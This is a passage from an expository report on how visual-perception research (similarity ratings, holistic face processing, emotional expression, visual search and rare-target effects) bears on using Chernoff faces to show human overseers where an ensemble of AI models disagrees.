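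The reversal depends on how unequal the weights are. If eyebrow height had a weight of 0.5, the tumour case would have a perceived spread of 0.15 and would correctly look more divided. In this example, the order flips only when eyebrow height has less than a third of the mouth's weight.

### Why one correction cannot repair the total

Because some facial features count more than others, the error in how large a disagreement looks depends on which features the members differ on. An overseer therefore can't learn one correction for every case, as they could if faces always made disagreement look, say, half its true size and they only had to double the impression. The table uses the same invented weights.

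| Where the members differ | Standard deviation, mouth | Standard deviation, eyebrows | True spread | Perceived spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Eyebrows | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Eyebrows | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.125 |

Multiplying the perceived spread by four would correct the cases in which only the eyebrows differ, but it would also inflate the mild split on the mouth from 0.10 to 0.40. No formula based only on the perceived spread can correct both, because a split of 0.1 on the mouth and a split of 0.4 on the eyebrows both produce a perceived spread of 0.10. Any correction has to adjust each feature separately, for instance by rescaling the features before the program draws them.

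Unequal weights can also hide all disagreement about a variable. Values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, reached when half the models are at 0 and half are at 1. On the eyebrows, this split has a perceived spread of only 0.125. An overseer who escalates cases with a perceived spread of at least 0.15 would never escalate one because of the eyebrow variable alone.

When members differ on both features, the viewer is also likely to attribute the disagreement to the wrong variable. In the last row of the table, the eyebrows account for 90% of the true variance but only 36% of the perceived variance. An overseer looking for the cause of the split would start with the fracture, although most of the disagreement is about the tumour.

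The distortion is much smaller when each case has one face and the mouth shows a single disagreement score. Since every case uses the same feature, a higher score should always bend the mouth further, and the cases stay in order even if viewers misjudge how far apart they are. The distortion returns when a face shows several scores at once.

Features that don't depend on the current case also make disagreement harder to see. AI-Spectra's robots have 12 such features. Suppose they contribute a constant perceived spread of 0.3, and the members then diverge by 0.2 on a feature of weight 1 that depends on the case. The total rises from 0.30 to √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36. The viewer has to notice an increase of a fifth among faces that already vary, whereas the same 0.2 would stand out among identical faces. Chernoff warned in 1973, in a passage Nelson quotes, that noise in many variables can make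 it harder to see useful information in a few.

### Where the model may fail

These formulas use a square root, but another common rule, the city-block rule, adds up the weighted differences. If two members are 0.2 apart on the mouth and 0.6 apart on the eyebrows, the square-root rule gives a perceived difference of 0.25 and the city-block rule gives 0.35. *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* reports that when people perceive some properties of an object as a whole and others one by one, combining each group of properties separately and then adding the results fits better than either rule. The choice of rule does not affect the example with the two X-rays, because the members differ on only one feature for each X-ray.

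A deeper objection is that similarity may not behave like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that many qualitative features describe a face better than a few quantitative dimensions do. This objection is weaker for Chernoff faces than for real ones, since a program draws them from a short list of numbers. But viewers may still react to qualities not on the list, such as whether a face looks friendly.

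Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, tested the assumptions behind distance models by having 244 high school and undergraduate students judge the similarity of forms and figures. Differences in quantitative attributes made differences in qualitative attributes look larger. In the model above, however, each feature adds to the squared difference independently of the others. This may work poorly for AI-Spectra's robots, which have both qualitative attributes, such as whether a checkmark badge is present, and quantitative ones, such as the position of the pupils.

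Gati and Tversky also found that two objects looked more alike after the same attribute was added to both. In a distance model, the addition should have no effect, because a shared value adds zero to the difference. If the result carries over to faces, any ear or nose that a designer adds for realism and keeps the same on every face will make disagreeing AI models look a little more alike.

A feature's weight may not be fixed. Valentine argues that a feature's salience varies from one face to another, depending on how unusual it is compared with the faces the viewer knows. An extremely long nose would then draw more attention than a medium one. Using one weight per feature would overstate how much viewers notice small differences near the middle of the range and understate how much they notice extreme values. The extra attention to extreme values could help an overseer spot an outlying model,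 but it makes the general impression of spread harder to calibrate.

### When one feature changes another

The drawing itself causes a problem that even perfect knowledge of viewers' perception would not solve. De Soete and De Corte point out that when some features of a Chernoff face take extreme values, others may lose their effect. Nose length is the standard example. *Chernoff Faces* (Höller, Eichhaber and colleagues, 2013) shows a pair of drawings in which changing only the nose length alters six other features.

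If a program places the mouth somewhere between the tip of the nose and the chin, two models that disagree on the variable for mouth position will have more similar faces when they share a high value on the variable for the nose, because a longer nose leaves the mouth less room to move. Let the distance from the centre of the face to the chin be 1. If the nose reaches down to 0.1, the mouth has a gap of 0.9 to move in, and changing its setting from 0.2 to 0.8 moves it by 0.54. If the nose reaches down to 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the same change moves the mouth by only 0.30.

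The strongest feature can fade in the same way. Survo defines mouth curvature as 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle from which the program cuts the mouth. The depth of a smile then depends on the width of the mouth as well as on its curvature:

depth = R − √(R² − (width / 2)²)

If two mouths are both arcs of radius 1, one that is 1.0 wide has a depth of 0.134, while one that is 0.2 wide has a depth of 0.005 and looks like a short straight line. The visible bend is about 27 times smaller, even though the curvature is the same. A designer who follows the Ghent advice and puts the most important variable on mouth curvature should therefore keep mouth width constant. Otherwise a low value on the variable that sets width can hide a disagreement on the variable that sets curvature.

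Nelson describes the outline of the face as the container for the other features, so a change in its shape can markedly alter how they look. The large effect of face height at Ghent may therefore come partly from the way a taller outline moves the eyes and mouth. If the models in an ensemble disagreed only on the variable shown as face height, an overseer might see changes all over the face and conclude that the models differed on many variables.

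This kind of dependence makes a feature's weight vary with the values of all the other features. Eyebrow height might have a weight of 0.3 on one face and 0.1 on another, instead of 0.25 on every face. The same disagreement among AI models can then look different in two cases because the values the models agree on differ between those cases.

Better drawing can remove some of these links. In 1981, Flury and Riedwyl designed a face with more flexible curves so that extreme values on one feature would no longer suppress others. According to Nelson, they tested it by asking participants to sort about 20 pairs of twins into identical and fraternal, using faces drawn from the twins' body measurements. Participants were significantly more accurate with the new faces than with Chernoff's. The new faces also look more human, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the independent features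 and how much from the more natural drawing.

Kabulov (1992) proposed holding some features constant, including the face outline and eyebrow length, to make changes in the others easier to see. Nelson found no empirical test of this proposal. It would also prevent face height and eyebrow length from showing data, although they are two of the four features that had a clear effect in both Ghent sets. More of an ensemble's variables would then have to be assigned to features that viewers may overlook.

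## How features combine into an expression

Viewers would not perceive the features of a Chernoff face independently even if a program drew each one without affecting the others. They tend to see the face as a whole, often with a mood. This changes how much each feature counts and adds a meaning that is not in the data.

### Parts and wholes

Holistic processing means perceiving or remembering a face as a unit instead of as a list of parts. Tanaka and Farah (1993) define this strictly in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*. A holistic memory of a face includes what the eyes and nose look like but doesn't store either separately, whereas a memory of a house may store the door, windows and roof separately. Someone who remembers a face holistically should recognise its nose more easily in the face than by itself.

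They tested this on 20 psychology students. Each student learned the names of six male faces. A computer program had assembled these from three kinds of eyes, three noses and three mouths inside the same outline. The students also learned six scrambled faces, with the features in the wrong places. In one test they saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. In another they saw two complete faces, identical except for those same two noses, and had to say which was Larry. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A further experiment compared faces with houses, and Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) summarise its results.

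| Experiment | Material | Correct, part alone | Correct, part in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled faces | Normal faces | 62% | 73% |
| | Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| Houses | Normal faces | 65% | 77% |
| | Houses | 81% | 79% |

The complete faces differed only in the nose, so they contained no extra information about which answer was right. The gain of 11 or 12 points must therefore come from the way people store faces, and houses showed no such gain. This supports Chernoff's belief that people treat faces differently from other objects, but it doesn't show that the difference helps them read data.

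In one task, placing a feature inside a face seems to make changes to it harder to see. Logan, Gordon and Loffler (2017), in *Contributions of individual face features to face discrimination*, showed four observers, one of them an author, a simplified face for 110 milliseconds and then asked which of two pictures matched it. They first measured how much two faces had to differ when all the features changed together. Then they changed one feature at a time, either shown alone or inside an otherwise unchanged face. Eyebrows shown alone had to differ 4.47 times as much as the eyebrows of two barely distinguishable full faces. Inside an unchanged face, they had to differ 9.94 times as much. For the eyes, the figure rose from 4.07 alone to 5.94 inside a face. The paper's summary describes every feature as easier to tell apart alone, but the figure for the mouth fell from 3.34 alone to 2.90 inside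 a face.

The two experiments are compatible because the tasks differ. Tanaka and Farah's students had to remember a named face, and the rest of the face helped them remember it. Logan's observers had to notice a change in one feature, and the unchanged features made that harder. An overseer may need to do both. Recognising one of AI-Spectra's robots from an earlier case is like the memory task, while finding the one variable on which the models disagree is like noticing the changed feature.

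Trying to ignore part of a face only partly works. In *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, Quinn, Burton and Andrews (2025) joined half of a famous face to half of a stranger's and asked 64 participants whether the upper half was familiar. Participants were right 90.8% of the time when the halves lined up and 94.3% when they were out of line and no longer formed a face. Lining up the halves reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did so even though participants knew which half to judge.

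### The smile and the eyes

The mouth has an especially strong influence on how people see the rest of the face. Calvo, Fernández Martín and Nummenmaa (2013), in *A smile biases the recognition of eye expressions*, combined smiling mouths with fearful, neutral or other non-happy eyes. Participants judged only whether the eyes were happy. A cue drew their attention to the eyes, and a mask that followed their gaze kept them from looking directly at the mouth. They still judged the same eyes happy more often above a smile than above an unsmiling mouth or no mouth. They also took longer to correctly judge the eyes as not happy when the mouth was smiling. Some of the bias remained when the mouth and eyes were misaligned, and when the mouth appeared after the eyes.

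An earlier study by the same group shows how large the effect can be when people judge the whole face. Calvo, Fernández-Martín and Nummenmaa (2012), in *Perceptual, categorical, and affective processing of ambiguous smiling facial expressions*, asked 50 students whether photographed faces looked happy. They answered "happy" for 3% of neutral faces, but for 49% of faces that combined the same neutral eyes with a smile. Adding a smile to angry faces raised the rate from 1% to 33%. The eyes also mattered, since the rate was 96% for faces with both a smile and happy eyes.

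Turning the composite faces upside down made almost no difference, and neutral eyes with a smile still scored 48%. Inversion usually disrupts holistic processing, so part of the effect probably comes from the smile as a single conspicuous feature. The researchers also ran a program that estimates which parts of an image attract attention. It scored the eye region at 2.52 on average in the unsmiling faces and at 0.59 when the same eyes appeared above a smile. Each region's score depends on the rest of the picture, so a more conspicuous mouth lowered the score for the eyes.

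Calvo and Fernández-Martín found that a smile biased judgements of the eyes towards happiness more than an angry or sad mouth biased them towards anger or sadness. If this holds for Chernoff faces, a broad smile on one model's face will distort the viewer's reading of its eyes more than a deep frown on another's.

Fernández-Martín, Gutiérrez-García and Calvo found in *A Smile Radiates Outwards and Biases the Eye Expression* (2013) that the smile's influence also depends on distance, growing gradually as the mouth and eyes come closer together. When a Chernoff face uses its height or the position of its mouth to show data, this distance varies from one member to the next.

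### Why changing the weights is not enough

The weighted-distance model in the previous section gives each feature a fixed weight. A study by Parovel and Guidi (2026), *A smiling mouth expression modulates gaze appearance*, suggests that this is wrong for the eyes. Using photographs, they combined eyes from smiling and neutral faces with both smiling and neutral mouths, and 40 adults rated from 1 to 5 how bright the eyes looked.

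| Mouth | Neutral eyes | Smiling eyes | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, eyes alone | 2.27 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| Smiling | 3.28 | 3.57 | 0.28 |
| Neutral | 2.21 | 2.30 | 0.09 |

If eyes shown alone have a weight of 1, these differences correspond to a weight of about 0.29 above a smile and 0.09 above a neutral mouth. Suppose two models agree on the variable that controls the mouth but differ by 0.6 on the one that controls the eyes. The perceived difference between their faces would be 0.17 if both smile and 0.05 if both have neutral mouths, so an overseer would see the same disagreement as about three times larger when the faces smile. These weights are only an illustration, because they come from ratings of brightness rather than judgements of similarity.

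One could let the eyes' weight vary with the mouth, but that would not be enough. Identical neutral eyes scored 2.21 above a neutral mouth and 3.28 above a smile. This gap of 1.07 is larger than the 0.97 between eyes that really did differ. In the distance model, identical eyes have a difference of zero, and any weight times zero is still zero. The model would first have to calculate how the eyes look in context, for example with

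apparent eye value = own value + pull × mouth value

where the pull is the strength of the mouth's influence. Take an invented pull of 0.5. Two models both have an eye value of 0.5, but their mouth values are 0.8 and 0.2. Their eyes appear to be at 0.9 and 0.6, so the overseer sees a disagreement that doesn't exist. Now suppose one model has a mouth value of 0.8 and an eye value of 0.3, while the other has 0.2 and 0.6. Both pairs of eyes appear to be at 0.7, and a real disagreement disappears. Even this formula is too simple, because it shifts the apparent eye values without shrinking the differences between them, as the ratings do.

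Participants always saw the complete faces before the isolated eyes, so they may have used the rating scale differently in the two parts. Parovel and Guidi concede that participants' expectations may also have affected their answers. The comparison between smiling and neutral mouths is more reliable because those faces appeared together in random order.

### Moods that come from the mapping

People also read emotion into faces, even if the designer intended none. In *Visualization of a multidimensional point cloud as a 3D swarm of avatars*, Luchowski and Pojda (2025) warn that some expressions may look "friendly" or "untrustworthy" regardless of the data.

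Suppose a model examines an X-ray, gives a tumour a probability of 0.9, and rates the image's blur at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One score sets the curvature of the mouth, from −4 (a deep frown) at 0 to 4 (a broad smile) at 1. The other sets the slant of the eyebrows, from level at 0 to 30° down towards the nose at 1. If the tumour score controls the mouth and the blur score controls the eyebrows, the face smiles with nearly level eyebrows and looks happy. If the assignments are swapped, it frowns with steeply slanted eyebrows and looks angry.

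| Mapping | Mouth curvature | Eyebrow slant | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour on the mouth, blur on the eyebrows | −4 + 8 × 0.9 = 3.2 | 30° × 0.1 = 3° | Friendly |
| Blur on the mouth, tumour on the eyebrows | −4 + 8 × 0.1 = −3.2 | 30° × 0.9 = 27° | Hostile |

Another model might also rate the blur at 0.1 but give the tumour a probability of only 0.1. Under either mapping, its face has a mouth curvature of −3.2 and eyebrows that slant by 3°, so it probably looks sad. The two models disagree by 0.8 on the tumour under both mappings, but the overseer sees a cheerful face beside a sad one with one mapping and two frowning faces, one of them angry, with the other.

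An overseer could mistake the expression for a verdict on the case or on the model, and either mistake could be harmful. The friendly face might suggest that the patient is well, although it shows a probable tumour. The hostile face might make the overseer distrust the model that found the tumour. There is evidence that expression affects trust in real people's faces. *Visual Attention Mechanisms in Happiness vs. Trustworthiness Processing of Facial Expressions*, an eye-tracking study by Calvo, Krumhuber and Fernández-Martín, found that smiling mouths and happy eyes made people look more trustworthy as well as happier.

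The expressions of AI-Spectra's robots probably fit the data for some features but not others. Red cheeks look like a blush, which suits the low confidence they represent. But a mouth tilted by up to 20° could look like a smirk, although the tilt only shows that the developers rotated the training images.

### Expression as a deliberate code

Some designers see an advantage in readers' tendency to see emotion in a face, and choose the mapping so that the expression conveys the message. Loizides and Slater, in *The Empathic Visualisation Algorithm (EVA)*, present their method as "Chernoff faces revisited" and start from a company balance sheet. With a face that looks well when the company is doing well, the reader would not have to work through the rows.

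The designer of such a face has to decide what counts as doing well. In Loizides and Slater's example, total share capital and reserves rise from 3,386,000 to 4,878,000 over five columns, while the profit and loss account rises to 2,690,000, falls to 2,381,000 and rises again to 2,644,000. Whether the face should smile in the fourth column depends on how much weight the designer gives each row.

In 1979, six years after Chernoff's paper, Moriarity's *Communicating Financial Information Through Multidimensional Graphics* used Chernoff faces to show financial performance. In *Improving the communication of accounting information through cartoon graphics*, Smith and Taffler asked people with different levels of accounting knowledge to use cartoon faces, full accounting statements or financial ratios to predict which companies would go bankrupt. Participants processed the faces fastest.

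Speed would also help an overseer with a long queue of cases, if the quick impression is correct. Even in accounting, whether it is correct depends partly on how variables are mapped to facial features. Elhassy's *Schematic faces and financial predictions* looked for ways to make faces more informative about bankruptcy by examining which ratios to include, what to assume about their distribution and which facial feature should show each one.

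Bankruptcy suits this approach because nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, so the face for a healthy company can smile and the face for a failing one can frown. Many outputs of AI models are not clearly good or bad. If an ensemble sorts comments into two types, there is no reason to give either type a smile. If a model correctly reports a tumour, a frown would suit the patient's diagnosis but not the model's performance.

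A disagreement score seems a better candidate for the mouth, with a smile for agreement and a frown for a split. This would draw attention to the cases that most need review, but it would also make shared errors look reassuring. The comments on which Na and Kim's models agreed with one another but not with the human reference would get the broadest smile. A straight mouth for agreement and a frown for disagreement would be safer, since it would still flag the splits without presenting unanimity as good news. However, it would use only half the mouth's range.

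### From photographs to line drawings

The studies of smiles used photographs, and a Chernoff face has only a few lines, but people seem to process simpler faces holistically too. Tanaka and Farah's faces were computer-made, and Davidoff (1986), in *The mental representation of faces*, used even simpler drawings. Thirty people saw each drawing for 350 milliseconds and then picked one of its features from five alternatives, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They recognised the eyes 81.3% of the time when the drawing also had a nose and mouth, but only 56.7% of the time when leaves and a car replaced those features. The advantage was smaller for mouths, at 61.3% against 51.3%, and there was no reliable advantage for noses.

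A drawing can get some of this benefit without being a complete face. In another of Davidoff's experiments, eight people viewed drawings that each combined one facial feature with two objects, such as a telephone and leaves. They recognised the eyes 80% of the time in the normal position and 63.8% of the time at the bottom. AI-Spectra's robots have eyes and mouths in roughly the usual places, so viewers may treat them partly as faces despite the antennas and ear-pieces.

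*Shared Neural Codes for Emotion Recognition in Emoji and Human Faces* (Ely, Kelsey and Ambrus, 2026) reports common patterns in people's electrical brain activity when they look at emotional expressions in emoji and in real faces. An emoji is much closer to a Chernoff face than a photograph is. But designers draw each emoji to show one familiar emotion, while the data behind a Chernoff face can combine a broad smile with angry eyebrows and tiny eyes.

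It is reasonable to guess that a smile affects how viewers judge the eyes of a Chernoff face in the same direction as in the 2012 photographs, but the size of the effect is unknown. All the smiles in the photographs had open mouths and visible teeth, which stand out sharply from the surrounding skin. The mouth of a Chernoff face may be a single curved line, no darker than the eyebrows, so it might draw less attention and influence those judgments less. But a cartoon has little else to look at, and the Ghent students responded more to the curvature of the mouth than to any other feature. Researchers could settle this by asking viewers to judge the eyes of Chernoff faces while only the mouth changes.

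## Finding the one model that differs among many faces

An overseer who wants to know which model in an ensemble differs from the rest has to find its face before interpreting it. This is easy with five faces, but with fifty it may take so long that a busy overseer stops looking. The search time also depends on which facial feature differs.

### Search slopes

Psychologists call this kind of task visual search. A person looks for one target among other items, called distractors, while the experimenter varies the number of items and times the answers. The search slope is the extra time per added item, in milliseconds (ms). If a viewer takes about 600 ms with either 10 or 20 items, the slope is flat and the target stands out at once, like a red dot among grey ones. If the time rises from 600 ms with 10 items to 1,100 ms with 20, the slope is 50 ms per item, and the viewer seems to be checking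 the items one by one.

Nelson, Dow and colleagues (1997), in *Visual Search Processes and the Multivariate Point Symbol*, give the usual rules of thumb. A slope below about 6 ms per item suggests that the viewer takes in all the items together, and a slope above 20 ms suggests one-by-one checking. The number of items also matters differently when there is no target. Someone who checks items in random order finds a target halfway through on average, but must check every item to be sure that there is none. If each check takes b milliseconds and there are s items, then

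time with a target = a + b × s / 2

time without a target = a + b × s

where a covers everything else, such as pressing the key. The slope without a target should therefore be twice the slope with one.

In real searches, people skip items that look unpromising, give up early and recheck items they have already rejected, as Michaelsen, Janczyk and Liesefeld (2026) point out in *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search*. In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) defends slopes as useful but warns against using them simply to label a search as serial or parallel. For an overseer, the time each extra face adds matters much more than the label.

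### Ninety students and a crime map

Nelson and colleagues measured this effect for Chernoff faces. Ninety students at San Diego State University searched maps of 9, 16 or 23 counties, with one face in each county. The researchers told them that the faces represented crime data, such as total assaults and total murders. Head size, eye size, nose size and mouth orientation each had a high or a low setting. On every trial, a student saw the target face alone, then the map, and pressed a key to indicate whether the target was on the map. Half the maps contained the target.

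In the easiest trials the target differed from every other face on one feature. The researchers expected it to stand out at once, but the slope was 46.7 ms per face when the target was present and 88.8 ms when it was absent. The ratio is 1.9, close to the 2 that one-by-one checking predicts. Average times were 1.9 and 2.6 seconds. If the average map had 16 faces, these figures give

time with a target ≈ 1,160 + 46.7 × number of faces

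time without a target ≈ 1,130 + 88.8 × number of faces

The starting times are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference comes from checking more faces. The researchers suspect that the complex faces and cluttered map slowed the search.

The 46.7 ms is an average over features that differed in difficulty. Students were fastest and most accurate when the head size changed and had the most trouble when the mouth's orientation changed, with the eyes and nose in between. Even when the head size changed, search time increased with the number of faces.

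The average probably also makes searching the faces look faster than it would be in practice. Nelson and colleagues discarded 693 of the 7,584 responses because they were extremely slow. This is a standard way to stop a few lapses from dominating an average, but an overseer would still have to spend time on such searches.

### Dissenters that differ only in a combination

Sometimes a face differs from all the others only in its combination of features. Suppose ten models read an X-ray, with head size showing the probability of a fracture and eye size the probability of a tumour. Five models report only a fracture, so their faces have large heads and small eyes. Four report only a tumour, so their faces have small heads and large eyes. The last model reports both, so its face is the only one with both a large head and large eyes.

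The San Diego students searched for targets like this too. Half the distractors had one of the target's two distinguishing features, and the rest had the other.

| What sets the target apart | Slope, target present (ms per face) | Slope, target absent | Average time, target present (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 46.7 | 88.8 | 1.9 |
| Head size and mouth orientation | 79.5 | 146.5 | 2.3 |
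| Head size and the size of a part, such as the eyes | 80.4 | 139.8 | 2.6 |
| Mouth orientation and the size of another part | 119.9 | 249.4 | 3.8 |
| Sizes of two parts, such as eyes and nose | 134.1 | 195.2 | 3.0 |

Finding a combination of features took longer, but the delay was much smaller when one feature was the size of the whole head. This comparison drew on earlier experiments with coloured houses, in which people could direct their attention to a green house with red windows but not to a house that was half red and half green. In the first house, one colour belongs to the whole and the other to a part, and the visual system seems to detect that relation before it inspects the houses one at a time.

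Accuracy followed a similar pattern. When a target was present, the error rate (apparently a proportion) was 0.09 for a single feature and for both kinds of combination that included the head, but 0.17 for both kinds that did not. If an overseer needs to spot models that combine two findings in an unusual way, one of the two variables should probably control head size.

### What viewers see in two seconds

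Limiting the viewing time tests more directly whether a face stands out at once. Morris and colleagues showed 24 people screens of 5, 10, 25 or 50 Chernoff faces for either 0.4 or 2 seconds. The target was either a face with small eyes, inward-slanting eyebrows or both, or one specific face. Most other features varied at random. After each screen, the participants circled yes or no to report whether they had seen the target. Tests of this kind commonly use 0.25 seconds, but the software could not keep to that consistently, so the study used longer times.

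The extra time didn't help them. At 0.4 seconds their accuracy was within about four points of the 50% expected from guessing. At 2 seconds it was 68%, calculated from the published analysis of variance, and it was lower on screens with more faces. The number of faces accounted for about four times as much of the variation in accuracy as the kind of target did.

These results rest on few trials. The published analysis has 384 answers at each duration, which is one from each of the 24 people for each combination of four targets and four numbers of faces. The accuracy for small eyes among 25 faces, for example, comes from 24 yes-or-no answers and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The study can show that crowded screens are harder, but it's a weak basis for ranking features.

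People nevertheless often cite the paper for a ranking of features. Its summary describes eye size and eyebrow slant as the most accurate, and Nelson's 2007 review cites it as part of the evidence that eye size is highly noticeable. The detailed results don't support that ranking. In them, "eye size and eyebrow slant" scored 16% above small eyes and 11% above the specific face. Small eyes were the only target defined by eye size alone, so the high score must belong to the target that had both small eyes and slanted eyebrows.

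The scores can be reconstructed. If the gaps were 16 and 11 answers out of 96, only one set of whole numbers fits the published sums of squares:

| Target | Correct answers at 2 seconds, out of 96 (reconstructed) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small eyes and slanted eyebrows together | 74 | 77% |
| Slanted eyebrows | 68 | 71% |
| One specific face | 63 | 66% |
| Small eyes | 58 | 60% |

On this reading, eye size alone was the hardest of the four targets to find. The study had too few trials to establish a difference in difficulty between small eyes and slanted eyebrows, but its results don't support relying on eye size alone.

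The combined target was easy to find here, while combinations were hard for the students in San Diego, because the distractors were different. On the maps, each distractor shared one of the target's two distinguishing features. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, the other faces apparently had neither small eyes nor slanted eyebrows, so the target differed from all of them in two ways. A model that differs from the others on two variables should likewise be easier to find than one that differs on only one of them. A designer could get the same advantage for a single important variable by mapping it to two facial features.

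### Turning the faces upside down

If people's skill at perceiving faces helps them search, they should be slower when the faces are upside down, because inversion interferes with face perception but keeps all the lines of the drawing.

In *Visual Search Efficiency for Features in Chernoff Faces* (2013), Siva, Chaparro and colleagues ran this test with displays of 5, 10 or 15 faces and no time limit. Participants looked for an odd one out among neutral faces, and on half the trials one face differed from the rest by a single feature. This is closer to an overseer's job than the map task, in which the students saw the target beforehand. An overseer knows that some model may disagree with the rest, but doesn't know what its face will look like.

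Turning the faces upside down made no observable difference to how efficiently people searched. Search was faster for some features than for others, and was particularly slow for a change in eyebrow position.

*Evaluation of the Presence of a Face Search Advantage in Chernoff Faces* (Sivagnanasundaram, Chaparro and Palmer, 2013), a conference paper from the same group, reports the same result for inversion but no significant differences among the features "tested together". The experiment used two sets of faces, so eyebrow position may have been slower only than features in the other set. Until someone settles this, the result for eyebrows is only suggestive.

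The inversion result is evidence against a special benefit from face perception, at least in search. But search among photographs of real faces can give the same result, so it doesn't show that viewers treat Chernoff faces differently from real ones. In *Inter-trial priming does not affect attentional priority in asymmetric visual search* (Amunts, Yashar and Lamy, 2014), 34 students looked for a face with a different expression among three or six photographs of one person. Half saw upright faces and half saw inverted ones.

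| Target | Upright (ms per face) | Inverted (ms per face) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry face among neutral faces | 35 | 34 |
| Neutral face among angry faces | 56 | 52 |

People surely perceive upright photographs of faces as faces, but this didn't make the search more efficient. They may have looked for a local difference, such as the shape of the mouth, which is visible whether the face is upright or inverted. Other evidence is mixed. The review *Emotions and personality traits as high-level factors in visual attention* describes an experiment by Calvo and Nummenmaa in which inversion made search slower and less accurate overall, but the effect was significant only for sad, fearful and angry faces. Happy and surprised faces were the easiest to find, which an analysis of the images attributed to conspicuous features rather than emotional meaning.

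Some early experiments reported flat slopes for faces. In one of them, according to *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, an angry face stood out from a crowd of any size. Later work also found flat slopes for objects, which undermines the claim that faces are special.

In the photographs, search also took 35 ms per face for an angry face among neutral ones, but 56 ms for a neutral face among angry ones. This asymmetry could matter for ensembles. Suppose mouth curvature shows a probability. If nine models give 0.5 and one gives 0.1, the outlier is a frown among straight mouths. If the values are swapped, it is a straight mouth among frowns. The disagreement is equally large in both cases, but if Chernoff faces behave like the photographs, an overseer will find the frown sooner. The weighted-distance model used earlier can't capture this, because the distance between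 two faces is the same in both directions.

### Why the rankings conflict

The search studies and the similarity ratings agree about some features and conflict about others.

| Feature | Similarity ratings in Ghent | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the head or face | Strong (height) | Best of four features on the maps |
| Mouth | Strongest (curvature) | Worst of four features on the maps (orientation) |
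| Eye size | Strong (length) | In between on the maps; hardest of four targets at 2 seconds, as reconstructed |
| Eyebrow slant | Significant in one set of two | Better than small eyes at 2 seconds, as reconstructed |
| Eyebrow height | Weak | Particularly slow |

The studies conflict most over the mouth, perhaps partly because they changed different things about it. De Soete and De Corte varied its curvature, and Nelson and colleagues varied its orientation. If "orientation" means tilt, the poor result is weak evidence about smiles. If it means a flip from a smile to a frown, the conflict is real, plausibly because a flipped curve keeps the same length, thickness and darkness, so the viewer must look closely enough to see which way it bends. A change in size, by contrast, alters how much ink and space a feature takes up. Nelson and colleagues note that orientation was also less effective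 than colour, size or shape in an earlier study of map symbols.

The tasks also differ in how well people can see each face. The Ghent students had roughly 17 seconds for each pair of faces, each drawn to fit a square 10.8 cm wide. The San Diego students usually finished a whole map of single-feature targets in two or three seconds, and most of its faces must have been much smaller. Someone who glances across a map sees most faces out of the corner of the eye, where detail is poor, so they can still notice a large head but may miss the curve of a small mouth.

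A pilot study by Nelson and colleagues supports this explanation. The researchers found no significant differences among the four features when people only had to tell pairs of faces apart. The differences appeared when people had to search. So a designer can't choose features for search by checking that each change is visible in a pair of faces.

Like the Ghent ranking, the search rankings hold only for the settings the researchers chose. Morris and colleagues tested only small eyes, and the asymmetry in the photographs suggests that one end of a scale can be easier to find than the other. A face with unusually large eyes might have been easier to find.

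The search results are more relevant to an overseer looking for models that disagree with the rest. The Ghent advice to favour mouth curvature makes sense for comparing two faces side by side, but head size has better support for a screen full of faces.

### From ten members to fifty

Multiplying the slopes from the maps by the number of faces roughly estimates the search time an ensemble adds. The table leaves out the time that does not depend on the number of faces, about 1.1 seconds for a single-feature target.

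| What sets the dissenter apart | 10 members: dissenter present | 10 members: none | 50 members: dissenter present (extrapolated) | 50 members: none (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 2.3 s | 4.4 s |
| Head size and the size of a part | 0.8 s | 1.4 s | 4.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Sizes of two parts | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 6.7 s | 9.8 s |

Ten faces is within the range the researchers tested, but 50 is more than twice their largest number. The figures for 50 members therefore assume that search time stays linear in the number of faces well beyond the data, which may not be true. Fifty faces must either spread over a larger area, which puts more of them far from where the viewer is looking, or crowd together. Michaelsen and colleagues explain that each change affects search times independently of the number of items.

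Checking the faces for 1,000 cases without dissenters would take about 15 minutes with 10 members and 74 minutes with 50. Overseers under time pressure would presumably stop searching the larger displays early and miss some dissenters. The participants who had two seconds to search up to 50 faces were under similar pressure.

These estimates are also optimistic because every feature on the maps had only two settings. The outputs of real models vary continuously, so the faces of members that agree will not look identical. *Comparing Visual Search Efficiency Across Different Facial Characteristics* (2025) indicates how much this variety could slow the search. Its 87 participants looked for a different expression among two, four or six photographs, each of a different person. When there was an odd one out, each additional face added 230 ms, about five times the single-feature slope on the maps.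 At that rate 10 faces would add 2.3 seconds and 50 would add 11.5. Photographs differ from cartoons in many ways, so this isn't a forecast. But someone searching AI-Spectra's robots for a model that disagrees would likewise have to ignore all the features that show only how the networks were trained.

### Rare dissenters

In the experiments by Nelson and colleagues and by Siva and colleagues, half the displays contained a target. Overseers may see a model that disagrees far less often. For instance, the model copies that Lockfisch and colleagues trained disagreed on only 1.2% of blood cell images.

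People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original demonstration, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If those rates applied to 1,000 blood cell images with 12 splits, an overseer would miss about four splits at the 30% rate and about one at the 7% rate.

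*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from distractors.

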